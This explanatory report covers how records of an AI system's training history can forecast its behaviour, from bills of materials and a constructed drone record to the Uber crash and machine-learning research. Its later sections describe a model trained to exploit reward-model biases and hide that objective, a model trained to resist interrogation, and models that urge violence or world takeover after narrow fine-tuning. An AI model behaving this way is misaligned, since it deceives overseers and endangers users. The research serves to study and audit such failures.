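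Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender, a traffic-control project and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. The BlenderBot report raised questions that its model cards don't cover, including which outputs would lead the designers to take it offline. The team also set up a public repository for further reports, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) builds on the format to document systems that change after release. The format covers a system's ancestry less thoroughly, mentioning training order and starting models only as possible "engineering tricks". It also focuses mainly on a system's effect on society, so a person supervising a flight would have to search for the relevant parts.

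Datasheets, model cards and Reward Reports consist mostly of prose, which software can't easily check or compare. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins, extending the lists that software companies already use to find vulnerable code. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 people helped extend SPDX to AI. They considered 103 possible fields, kept fewer than 40 and made 11 of them compulsory, because they thought developers would be more likely to adopt a short list. The fields cover a model's architecture, training, evaluation metrics and limitations, and the origins, processing and known biases of its datasets.

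SPDX 3.0, the first version with these fields, came out in April 2024, and ISO/IEC (2026) lists it as a draft international standard. In January 2026, SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of version 3.1, intended for testing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new sections for hardware and for safety evidence. The safety section is meant to help developers show that they meet standards such as DO-178C for avionics software. With these additions, one linked file could eventually describe a drone's sensors, trained models and safety evidence. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a list of security checks and finds that neither has an explicit place for the results of probing a model while it runs.

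In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a voluntary list of minimum elements for these bills of materials. The list includes a model's predecessors, its training stages, the origins of its datasets and the methods behind any synthetic data. It also includes the type of reinforcement learning algorithm, but has no separate element for the reward or the simulator. Its performance indicators are security measures and operational figures such as uptime and response time. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may cover the subject in safety rules. These choices make sense for cybersecurity. If someone finds a hidden flaw in a public parent model, an operator can use the bills of materials to find every drone built on that model, but would learn little from them about how any of those drones flies near a building.

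The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a more general standard for provenance, called PROV, which it adopted in 2013 and has not replaced. PROV describes history as entities, activities and agents. The drone's current network, its parent model and the flight data are entities. The training run that used the model and data to produce the network is an activity, and the company that carried out the run is an agent. Standard relations connect them, so software can trace a network back to its data, or a faulty dataset forward to every network that depends on it. PROV does not specify which facts to record about each item, so a complete PROV graph could link the drone to "desert flights, set 4" without recording that the air was still on every flight.

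### A constructed record for a reconnaissance drone

The record below describes an imaginary drone similar to the one Tate and colleagues use as an example, and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and assumptions | Daytime photography of a chosen target, in light winds over flat terrain. Assumes a working radio link. |
| Architecture, sensors, action limits | A neural network sets heading, speed and height. A downward camera estimates ground speed, and satellite positioning corrects the estimate when available. Top airspeed 12 m/s. |
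| Reward | 100 points for a photograph of the target, minus 500 for a collision, minus 1 per second. |
| Data | 310 real flights at two inland desert sites, with coordinates for each. Labellers marked poles but not wires. |
| Simulator | Ground is a fixed photograph of soil, rock or grass. Wind is steady, with no gusts. |
| Training stages | First, obstacles in calm simulated air. Second, steady simulated wind over open ground. Third, the real desert flights. |
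| Human feedback | Three pilots ranked video clips for smoothness. No clip showed an obstacle. |
| Parent model and synthetic data | Image network adapted from a public model that trained on street photographs. One pole image in five is synthetic. |
| Tests | 50 flights over land with no collision. Missed 10 of 500 poles. Speed error 0.3 m/s over patterned ground, and 2 m/s in three simulated runs over a blank floor (all on version 2.2). |
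| Changes | Two months ago the developer replaced the speed estimator (version 2.3) and retested it over land in calm air. |

Some gaps in training become apparent only when an analyst checks the record against a particular mission. Suppose the supervisor's area contains a reservoir 300 metres wide. No entry in the record mentions water, and the permitted use does not exclude the reservoir, because it is flat. The developer could hardly have listed everything absent from the training, from snow to volcanic ash. But an analyst who knows about the reservoir can check the coordinates of the real flights, none of which crossed water, and the simulator's surfaces, which are only soil, rock and grass, and conclude that no training flights took place over water.

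The next step is to work out how the gap might affect the drone. The drone estimates its speed by following marks on the ground from one camera frame to the next. This works on land because the marks stay still, but waves move, and calm water may have no marks to follow. The drone will therefore probably misjudge its speed over water and drift off its route, especially if it loses satellite positioning.

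The blank-floor tests give a rough idea of how far. At 12 metres per second the drone crosses the reservoir in 25 seconds, and a speed error of 2 metres per second over that time puts it 50 metres from where it should be. If there are trees 30 metres from the planned route, it could hit them. The same arithmetic suggests that a crossing of up to 15 seconds, or 180 metres, would be safe.

The analyst should not pass this limit on to the supervisor, because the tests make drift more plausible but can't support a safe distance. A blank floor does not move, so the tests leave out the effect of waves, which could make the error larger. They also used version 2.2 of the software. The developer has since replaced the estimator that failed, and the new one might do better or worse over water.

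The supervisor's version could be this short:

- Situation: open water, including lakes and wide rivers.
- Expectation: the drone will probably misjudge its speed and drift off its route.
- Confidence: high that it never trained over water, medium that it will drift, low about how far or in which direction.
- Instruction: plan routes around water. If the drone strays over water, take the controls and fly it back over land. Do not order it to land.
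- Applies to: software version 2.3.

The confidence line has three parts because the evidence for each is different. Complete flight coordinates support the first, an argument about the camera and a few old tests support the second, and almost nothing supports the third. One overall rating of "medium" would have hidden these differences. The three ratings are still the analyst's judgement. The developer could improve on them by flying the drone across a lake at a safe height and comparing its speed estimates with satellite positions. Good results on a calm lake would justify changing the entry for calm lakes, but not for the sea.

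The instruction also depends on facts from outside the training history. Ordering the drone to land is often the safest response to strange behaviour, but over water it loses the aircraft. A supervisor who has practised the usual response may give the order there without thinking. An analyst who knew only the training data would have no reason to include the warning.

### Deriving the summary from the archive

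Even the table condenses the developer's full engineering archive, which would include every flight log, dataset, software version, simulator setting and test result. The archive has to be as complete as possible because nobody can tell beforehand which details will matter. For example, it probably seemed trivial that the simulator's ground never moved until someone asked about water.

Software can assemble much of this archive. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype training platform that automatically records the datasets, the model's details and the computing environment during each training run, then signs the result. The platform acts as a neutral third party, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the developer's account. A signature helps to show that the file is authentic and unaltered, but it doesn't make a list of desert flights any better as evidence about reservoirs.

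A supervisor needs information arranged by situation, such as water, gusts or wires, but an archive follows the system's history field by field, so the supervisor's summary can't just be a shortened archive. The entry on water drew on the intended use, the sensors, the data, the simulator, the tests and the latest change. Shortening each of these separately would have produced a line like "trained at two inland sites" and left the supervisor to work out the rest during the flight.

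An analyst could derive the summary in five steps:

1. List the conditions that the mission is likely to involve, including combinations of them.
2. Count the training flights and tests in the archive that match each one.
3. Where there are few or none, use the sensors, the reward and the nearest test results to work out what might go wrong.
4. Write an expectation, a confidence level and an instruction.
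5. Link each line to the archive entries behind it.

Software can do most of the second step if the archive labels its flights consistently. With 20 conditions, an analyst would have 210 cases to check (20 single conditions and 190 pairs), even without larger combinations. Software can also do some of the writing. Rajbahadur and colleagues report an industrial case study in which a bill of materials supplied parts of model cards. The third step still needs someone who understands how the drone works, and another analyst might reach a different answer.

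The supervisor should not be shown most of the 210 cases. A case is worth including if it is likely, its consequences are serious and the supervisor can do something about it. Suppose the drone hits thin wires half a second after they come into view. Warning the supervisor to watch for wires would be useless, because nobody can react in time. The mission planner needs that information instead, to keep routes away from power lines, and the licensing authority may need it to narrow the licence. Each could have a separate summary drawn from the same archive.

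The links in the fifth step keep the summary from going out of date unnoticed. PROV's relations would suit this, since they can mark a line in the summary as derived from particular tests and components. When the developer next replaces the speed estimator, software could find every line that depends on it and withdraw those lines until an analyst has checked them. But the warning about water should stay in place during the check, because removing it might suggest to the supervisor that the problem had gone away.

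## What can training history reveal about behaviour in new situations?

The reservoir warning in the constructed record is a forecast from a system's history, but it can't be tested because the drone is imaginary. Evidence about real systems comes mostly from investigators who already knew what had gone wrong. They could search the history for the fact that explained it, whereas a supervisor would have to pick out that fact from thousands of others before anything happened. An explanation found afterwards is therefore evidence of a record's predictive value only if someone could have reached the same conclusion beforehand.

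### A design assumption about pedestrians

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded.

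The car's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal, which depended on its class and location. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along the lane. Four rules mattered in Tempe:

- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could still predict that she would cross, but only from her movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
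- An object in the class "other" had no goal either, and the software treated it as stationary.
- Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions.
- If only braking beyond set limits could prevent a crash, the software held off braking for one second. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

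Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
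| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, the car no longer had room, and the one-second delay began. The alert sounded at 0.2 seconds. The operator had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down towards her phone, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

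Someone who had read the four rules could have worked out much of this before the crash. If a person crosses outside a crosswalk and the software keeps changing how it classifies her, it has neither a crossing goal for her nor a record of her movement. It then predicts that she will stay where she is or travel along her lane, and finds no conflict until she is almost in front of the car.

By then, the braking limits meant that the car could not slow down much before hitting her. One limit prevented braking from increasing by more than 5 metres per second squared in each second. Braking that builds at this rate reduces the car's speed by ½ × 5 × *t*² after *t* seconds, which over 1.2 seconds is 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. Even without the delay, a car that obeyed the limit would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

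According to NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A reader who knew only this would have predicted too many collisions with pedestrians. Test operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, yet none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The rule about discarded positions narrows the forecast to people whom the software has trouble classifying, and a woman pushing a bicycle is a plausible example. But a reader could not have learned from the rules how often such a person would step into the road.

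The design rules were a better guide to this particular hazard than the cars' past performance. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, which might have reassured anyone who looked only at their record.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This supports the NTSB's explanation, although Uber ran the simulation itself. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

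An earlier attempt to explain the crash shows why design information matters. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* for the Institute for Defense Analyses before NTSB had finished its investigation, and had only press reports to work from. They suggested that the software might have mistaken the woman for a harmless object, misjudged her position, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left it to the driver. They could not tell which of these had happened, but NTSB could because it had both the design rules and the car's data.

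It is less clear that a pedigree record would have saved the woman. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The operator would still have benefited from a line such as "brake for anyone crossing away from a crosswalk, without waiting for the car", because the car gave no useful warning.

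### Gaps in the training data

Engineers chose the rules that failed in Tempe, so the case mainly supports recording a system's design. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate gaps in training data with an image classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats or tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, even though its code and design contain no error.

Developers often have few examples of a rare event, so they repeat those examples until the training set contains about as many positive cases as negative ones. The system may then learn the peculiarities of those few pictures. Sparrow and colleagues point out that testing on held-back data has limited value here, because the test cases look so much like the training cases. If a drone's developer had only 40 photographs of pylons in fog and used each one a hundred times, a high test score on foggy pylons would be weak evidence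 that the drone could recognise others.

The same developer might also penalise false alarms more heavily than missed pylons during training, a practice Sparrow and colleagues describe as common for rare events. A reader could then predict that the drone would give few false alarms but overlook some real pylons.

### Several machines with one history

Sparrow and colleagues expect machines that share both design and training to fail in the same ways, which could lead to "coherent failures" across a military force, perhaps all at once. They offer no failure data, but the reasoning is strong. Two drones with the same parameters and stored information will respond identically to the same sensor readings. Uber's test Volvos all used the same system as the car that crashed, so any of them could have made the same error that night. Uber stopped testing on public roads in every location the next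 day.

Shared failures change which emergencies a supervisor can expect. Suppose one person supervises four drones and can fly only one by hand. Each drone has a 2 per cent chance of losing control in a strong gust. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one drone fails is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent, but the chance that two or more fail together is only about 0.23 per cent, or about one gust in 430.

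If the same gusts defeat all four drones, the chance of any failure falls to 2 per cent, but every failure involves the whole group. The average number of failures is 0.08 per gust in both cases. The supervisor with identical drones will have fewer emergencies, but will be unable to handle any of them alone. The 2 per cent figure doesn't show whether the drones fail together, but a record showing that all four run the same version would be evidence that they do.

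One failure is also more informative in a group with a common history. When one drone loses control, the supervisor learns nothing about the other three if failures are independent, but should bring them all out of the wind if failures are fully shared, because the others are about to lose control too. Real groups fall in between, because the drones meet a gust at different angles and their sensors wear differently. A developer could estimate how often the drones' failures are shared by flying pairs of them through similar gusts and counting how often both fail.

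An operator could reduce the risk by mixing drones with different histories, but the supervisor would then need an accurate mental model of each type and have to remember which type each drone was. Common ancestry also has advantages, since testing one unit provides some evidence about the others and a single correction can repair them all.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the outputs seem unrelated to that trait. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

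Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a student model on the remaining answers, without giving it the instruction, and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

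MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), an Italian news report on the *Nature* paper, says that student models based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without the training. Harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. The team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the output of badly behaved teacher models, but students trained on the rest still sometimes encouraged violence or crime. Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) takes its title from one such answer.

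According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, a Turkish news report, the trait did not pass from teacher to student when the two had different base models. It also did not pass when researchers showed a model the teacher's outputs without training it on them. The second result makes it unlikely that the numbers contain a message that any model could read.

A simplified calculation suggests why the common base model matters. Let *θ*₀ be the parameters of the base model, and let *θ*₀ + *δ* be those of a teacher that fine-tuning has changed slightly. On an input *x*, the change *δ* shifts the teacher's output by about *J*(*x*)*δ*, where the matrix *J*(*x*) gives the effect of each parameter on the output. A student that starts from *θ*₀ and takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output changes its parameters by

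Δ = *η* *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*δ*,

where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, we can multiply it by *δ*:

*δ*ᵀΔ = *η* |*J*(*x*)*δ*|².

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whether *x* is a question about owls or a list of numbers. The step usually brings the student's parameters a little closer to the teacher's, and the student may pick up the teacher's fondness for owls as a result. The argument fails for a student with a different base model, because *δ* no longer describes the difference between the two. It also covers only one step and a fine-tuned teacher, so it can't show how strong the effect will be, or fully explain why a teacher that was only given an instruction can pass on a trait.

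Later experiments have reproduced the effect but found it fragile. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a preference for cats transferred strongly in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and rules out the fine-tuning procedure itself as the source. Nief and colleagues found the effect in the same model and in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and the method failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans".

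Nief and colleagues traced much of the variation to the method of fine-tuning. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Before training, the Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 1.0 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared at rank 32 when they removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training data, and the wolf's share fell to 12.9 per cent.

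LoRA may not be the only cause. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent after full fine-tuning, but they could produce it by adding an explicit penalty that constrained how the model adapted. A common base model isn't strictly necessary either. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between different models, though it was much weaker, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits crossed between models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

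*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that preferences passed from teacher to student through worked solutions to maths problems and ordinary instructions and answers, as well as through lists of numbers. The students' accuracy on new maths problems stayed within one percentage point of a comparison group's, so a test of the skill the developer meant to teach would have shown nothing unusual.

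Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a standard audit of the data would miss the hidden signal. They also found a pattern in how such data shifts a model's parameters, so numerical methods might detect what a human reader can't. An analyst without those methods would learn more from the data's origin than from its contents. A record that listed only "10,000 number sequences, filtered, no mention of animals" would be accurate but wouldn't help the analyst predict a preference for owls. If it also named the teacher, the teacher's instructions and the base model, the analyst would know to test the student for the teacher's traits.

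Even this fuller record would not show whether a trait had passed from the teacher. In the wolf experiment, the same kind of data and the same base model gave results from 1 to 50 per cent, depending on a setting that few developers would think to record. The researchers knew what to look for because they had chosen the trait, but a developer who had never examined the teacher closely would not. These results also come from language models, so they are weaker evidence about a drone's flight controller.

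### A blind audit with and without the training data

Reading the training data can still help when the data openly describes the cause of the behaviour. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a version of its Claude model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the model learned of 52 invented biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit such biases for a higher score, whatever the user wanted, and to hide this.

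Four teams tried to identify the model's objective without being told what it was. The three that could examine the model's parameters and a sample of its training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

The result shows that detection was possible with enough access, but it does not isolate the value of the training data. The successful teams had both the data and the parameters, and no team had just one of the two. They may also have had different tools. According to chrisg777's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, only two of the teams could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Since only one team worked without the data, its failure may also partly reflect its members' skill or luck. A better comparison would include several teams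 with only the data and several with only the parameters.

There are still reasons to think the data helped. Notes by chrisg777 list searches of the training data by keyword and by meaning among the auditing methods. The United Nations University reports that sparse autoencoders let auditors connect the model's odd behaviour with training documents about the biases. These documents described in plain language what the model had learned, unlike the numbers in the owl experiment.

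Questioning the model was a poor substitute for examining its training data. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, built from Llama 3.3 and trained to resist interrogation. After that training, the model almost never confessed to an automated questioner. Another technique asks a model to write the user's next message, because training may have taught it to conceal its objective only when it speaks as the assistant. This technique revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples from the original model, but essentially failed on the new one. The study did not repeat the contest between teams, so it provides no further evidence of how much the training data helps an auditor.

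The original teams were specialists with time to investigate, and they were mainly explaining behaviour they already knew was suspicious. But chrisg777 writes that they also had to predict what else the model would do. VentureBeat reports which teams found the objective, but not whether any such predictions were correct.

The replication comes closer to a prediction about new behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues included all the biases in the first set of training documents, then left five out of the later stage, which taught the model to exploit biases by showing it better and worse answers. After that stage, the model also exploited those five more often. Someone who knew about the documents as well as the practised biases could have forecast this result, whereas the practised biases alone might have suggested that the model would ignore the other five. The forecast would have deserved less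 confidence if the developer had used a different training method, because the behaviour spread less well to unpractised biases when the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers.

The model had trained on descriptions of the five biases, so they were not wholly new to it. According to chrisg777, the original model also followed biases that it first encountered in a prompt, which is closer to a novel situation. In both cases, however, the researchers had designed the training to produce a general objective and were testing whether it had. An analyst who receives the history of an unfamiliar system has no such objective to test for, and has to infer from the record which lessons will carry over to new situations.

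## Why can behaviour surprise people who know the full training record?

An analyst who has read every entry in a pedigree record may still be unable to predict what the system will do. Some entries may be missing, but even a complete record may not be enough, because the same data and settings can produce systems that behave differently. A system can also earn full reward in training while learning to pursue a goal other than the one its developer rewarded, and training on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on many others.

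### Different systems from the same training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied why models that pass the same test can behave differently in use. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on this test. A developer who looks only at the score can only choose between these models arbitrarily.

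Suppose a drone estimates its speed over the ground as *ax* + *by*, where *x* is a camera reading, *y* is an airspeed reading, and *a* and *b* are weights learned in training. If every training flight is over land in still air, both readings always equal the true speed, so any weights that add up to 1 give perfect estimates on those flights.

Training starts from random weights. Because *x* and *y* are always equal, each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them never changes. A run that starts at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3. A run that starts at −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. The two drones agree on every training flight and disagree elsewhere (all speeds are in metres per second):

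| Condition | True speed | Camera | Airspeed | First drone's estimate | Second drone's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, still air | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Calm water, still air | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Land, headwind of 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 9 |

Two drones could have identical records except for the random seed, yet the first could be worse over water and better in a headwind than the second. The seed is the number software uses to generate random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Recording it helps a developer repeat the training run. But in a network with millions of weights, nobody could work out a drone's behaviour from the seed without repeating the run and testing the result.

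D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data. They cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink would help any model trained on those pictures to classify them, so a reader who knew about the markings could predict the fault. With underspecification, two models trained on the same pictures can have different faults.

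D'Amour and colleagues detected it by training the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed. They then compared the models on held-out data and on stress tests, such as distorted images or separate scores for different groups of patients. They found models that matched on the held-out data but differed on the stress tests in all four fields they studied: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

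Seeds still matter when developers fine-tune language models, as they now commonly do. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tests. On one test, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, the uncertainty that people usually quote for a test score. These results show that one run's score is an unreliable predictor of the next run's score, even under the same conditions.

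A developer could train five copies of the drone's network with different seeds and fly them all across a lake. If all five drifted the same way, the record would support a fairly firm prediction about a sixth. If they drifted in different directions, the developer should record that training did not determine this behaviour and that each new version needs its own test. Few developers are likely to do this for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

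### The coin at the end of the level

Training experience also may not determine which goal a system learns. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents handle new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward.

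In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels with a coin at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the system does nothing sensible. A supervisor is more likely to notice a drone that wobbles and gets stuck than one that flies smoothly to the wrong place.

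The reward in CoinRun was correct, and so a record that said "10 points for the coin, nothing for anything else" would be accurate. A careful reader of the level descriptions would also notice that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At least three goals therefore fit the training: get the coin, move right, or reach the wall. We can compare the first two with Bayes' rule:

P(coin | training) / P(right | training) = [P(coin) / P(right)] × [P(training | coin) / P(training | right)].

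Both goals lead to the same successful play on the training levels, so the last ratio is about 1. A reader who initially thought the two goals equally likely should still think so after seeing a million such levels.

Langosco and colleagues had to experiment on the finished agent to find out which goal it had learned. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This favours "move right" over "reach the wall" as the learned goal. The agent's training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. But the critic gave its highest values near the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels, and nobody could have inferred this from a description of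 those levels.

The agent's score would also have looked misleadingly like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, since a character running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

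Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Variation helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A pedigree record should therefore state how far and how often a target's position varied, because "position varied" could describe either case.

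A reader can sometimes make a reasonable guess about the learned goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that are achieved more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce in training. When they made keys plentiful, the agent collected far more than it needed. This fits their expectation, because collecting keys had always been useful in training and happened more often than opening chests.

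Other cases are harder to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training record would show that the colour yellow and the line shape had always appeared together, but a reader would need to know something about the network's tendencies to predict that the agent would follow colour over shape.

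These failures were consistent across random seeds, unlike those that D'Amour and colleagues studied, so a test of one agent would have been informative about the others. Suppose a reconnaissance drone's archive shows that every training target stood at the end of a dirt track. The drone may have learned to follow tracks to their ends. An analyst who spots the pattern can ask the developer to put a target in an open field and see where the drone goes. But the analyst may miss other patterns, because training flights have countless features in common.

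### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the model, when asked about unrelated subjects, expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, neither of which appeared in the training data. A comparison model fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

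The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions Betley's team had registered in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon found the effect outside programming, as they report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

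The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. Some of the obviously wrong answers were absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, so a reader who ranked the datasets by how alarming they looked would have put them in the wrong order.

The effect also appears in models trained on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested such models on 168 prompts outside the subject of their training. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent after bad financial advice and 27.3 per cent after bad sports advice.

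Fine-tuning on insecure code has a less reliable effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Another AI model scored their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10. The table shows how much more misaligned the insecure-code model was than the secure-code model, for the five models with a statistically significant effect (marked with an asterisk) for at least one seed.

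| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

For three of these models, the researchers detected an effect with one seed but not the other. We would expect this from underspecification, but two seeds are few, and a non-significant result does not show that the effect was absent.

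Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning and found that models mostly learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned outside that task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. The record should therefore include the number of training steps.

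The content of training data does not reliably predict how a system will behave. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the meaning the same. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code versions were on average 52.5 per cent less effective at causing misalignment than the advice versions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that results were highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. For example, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

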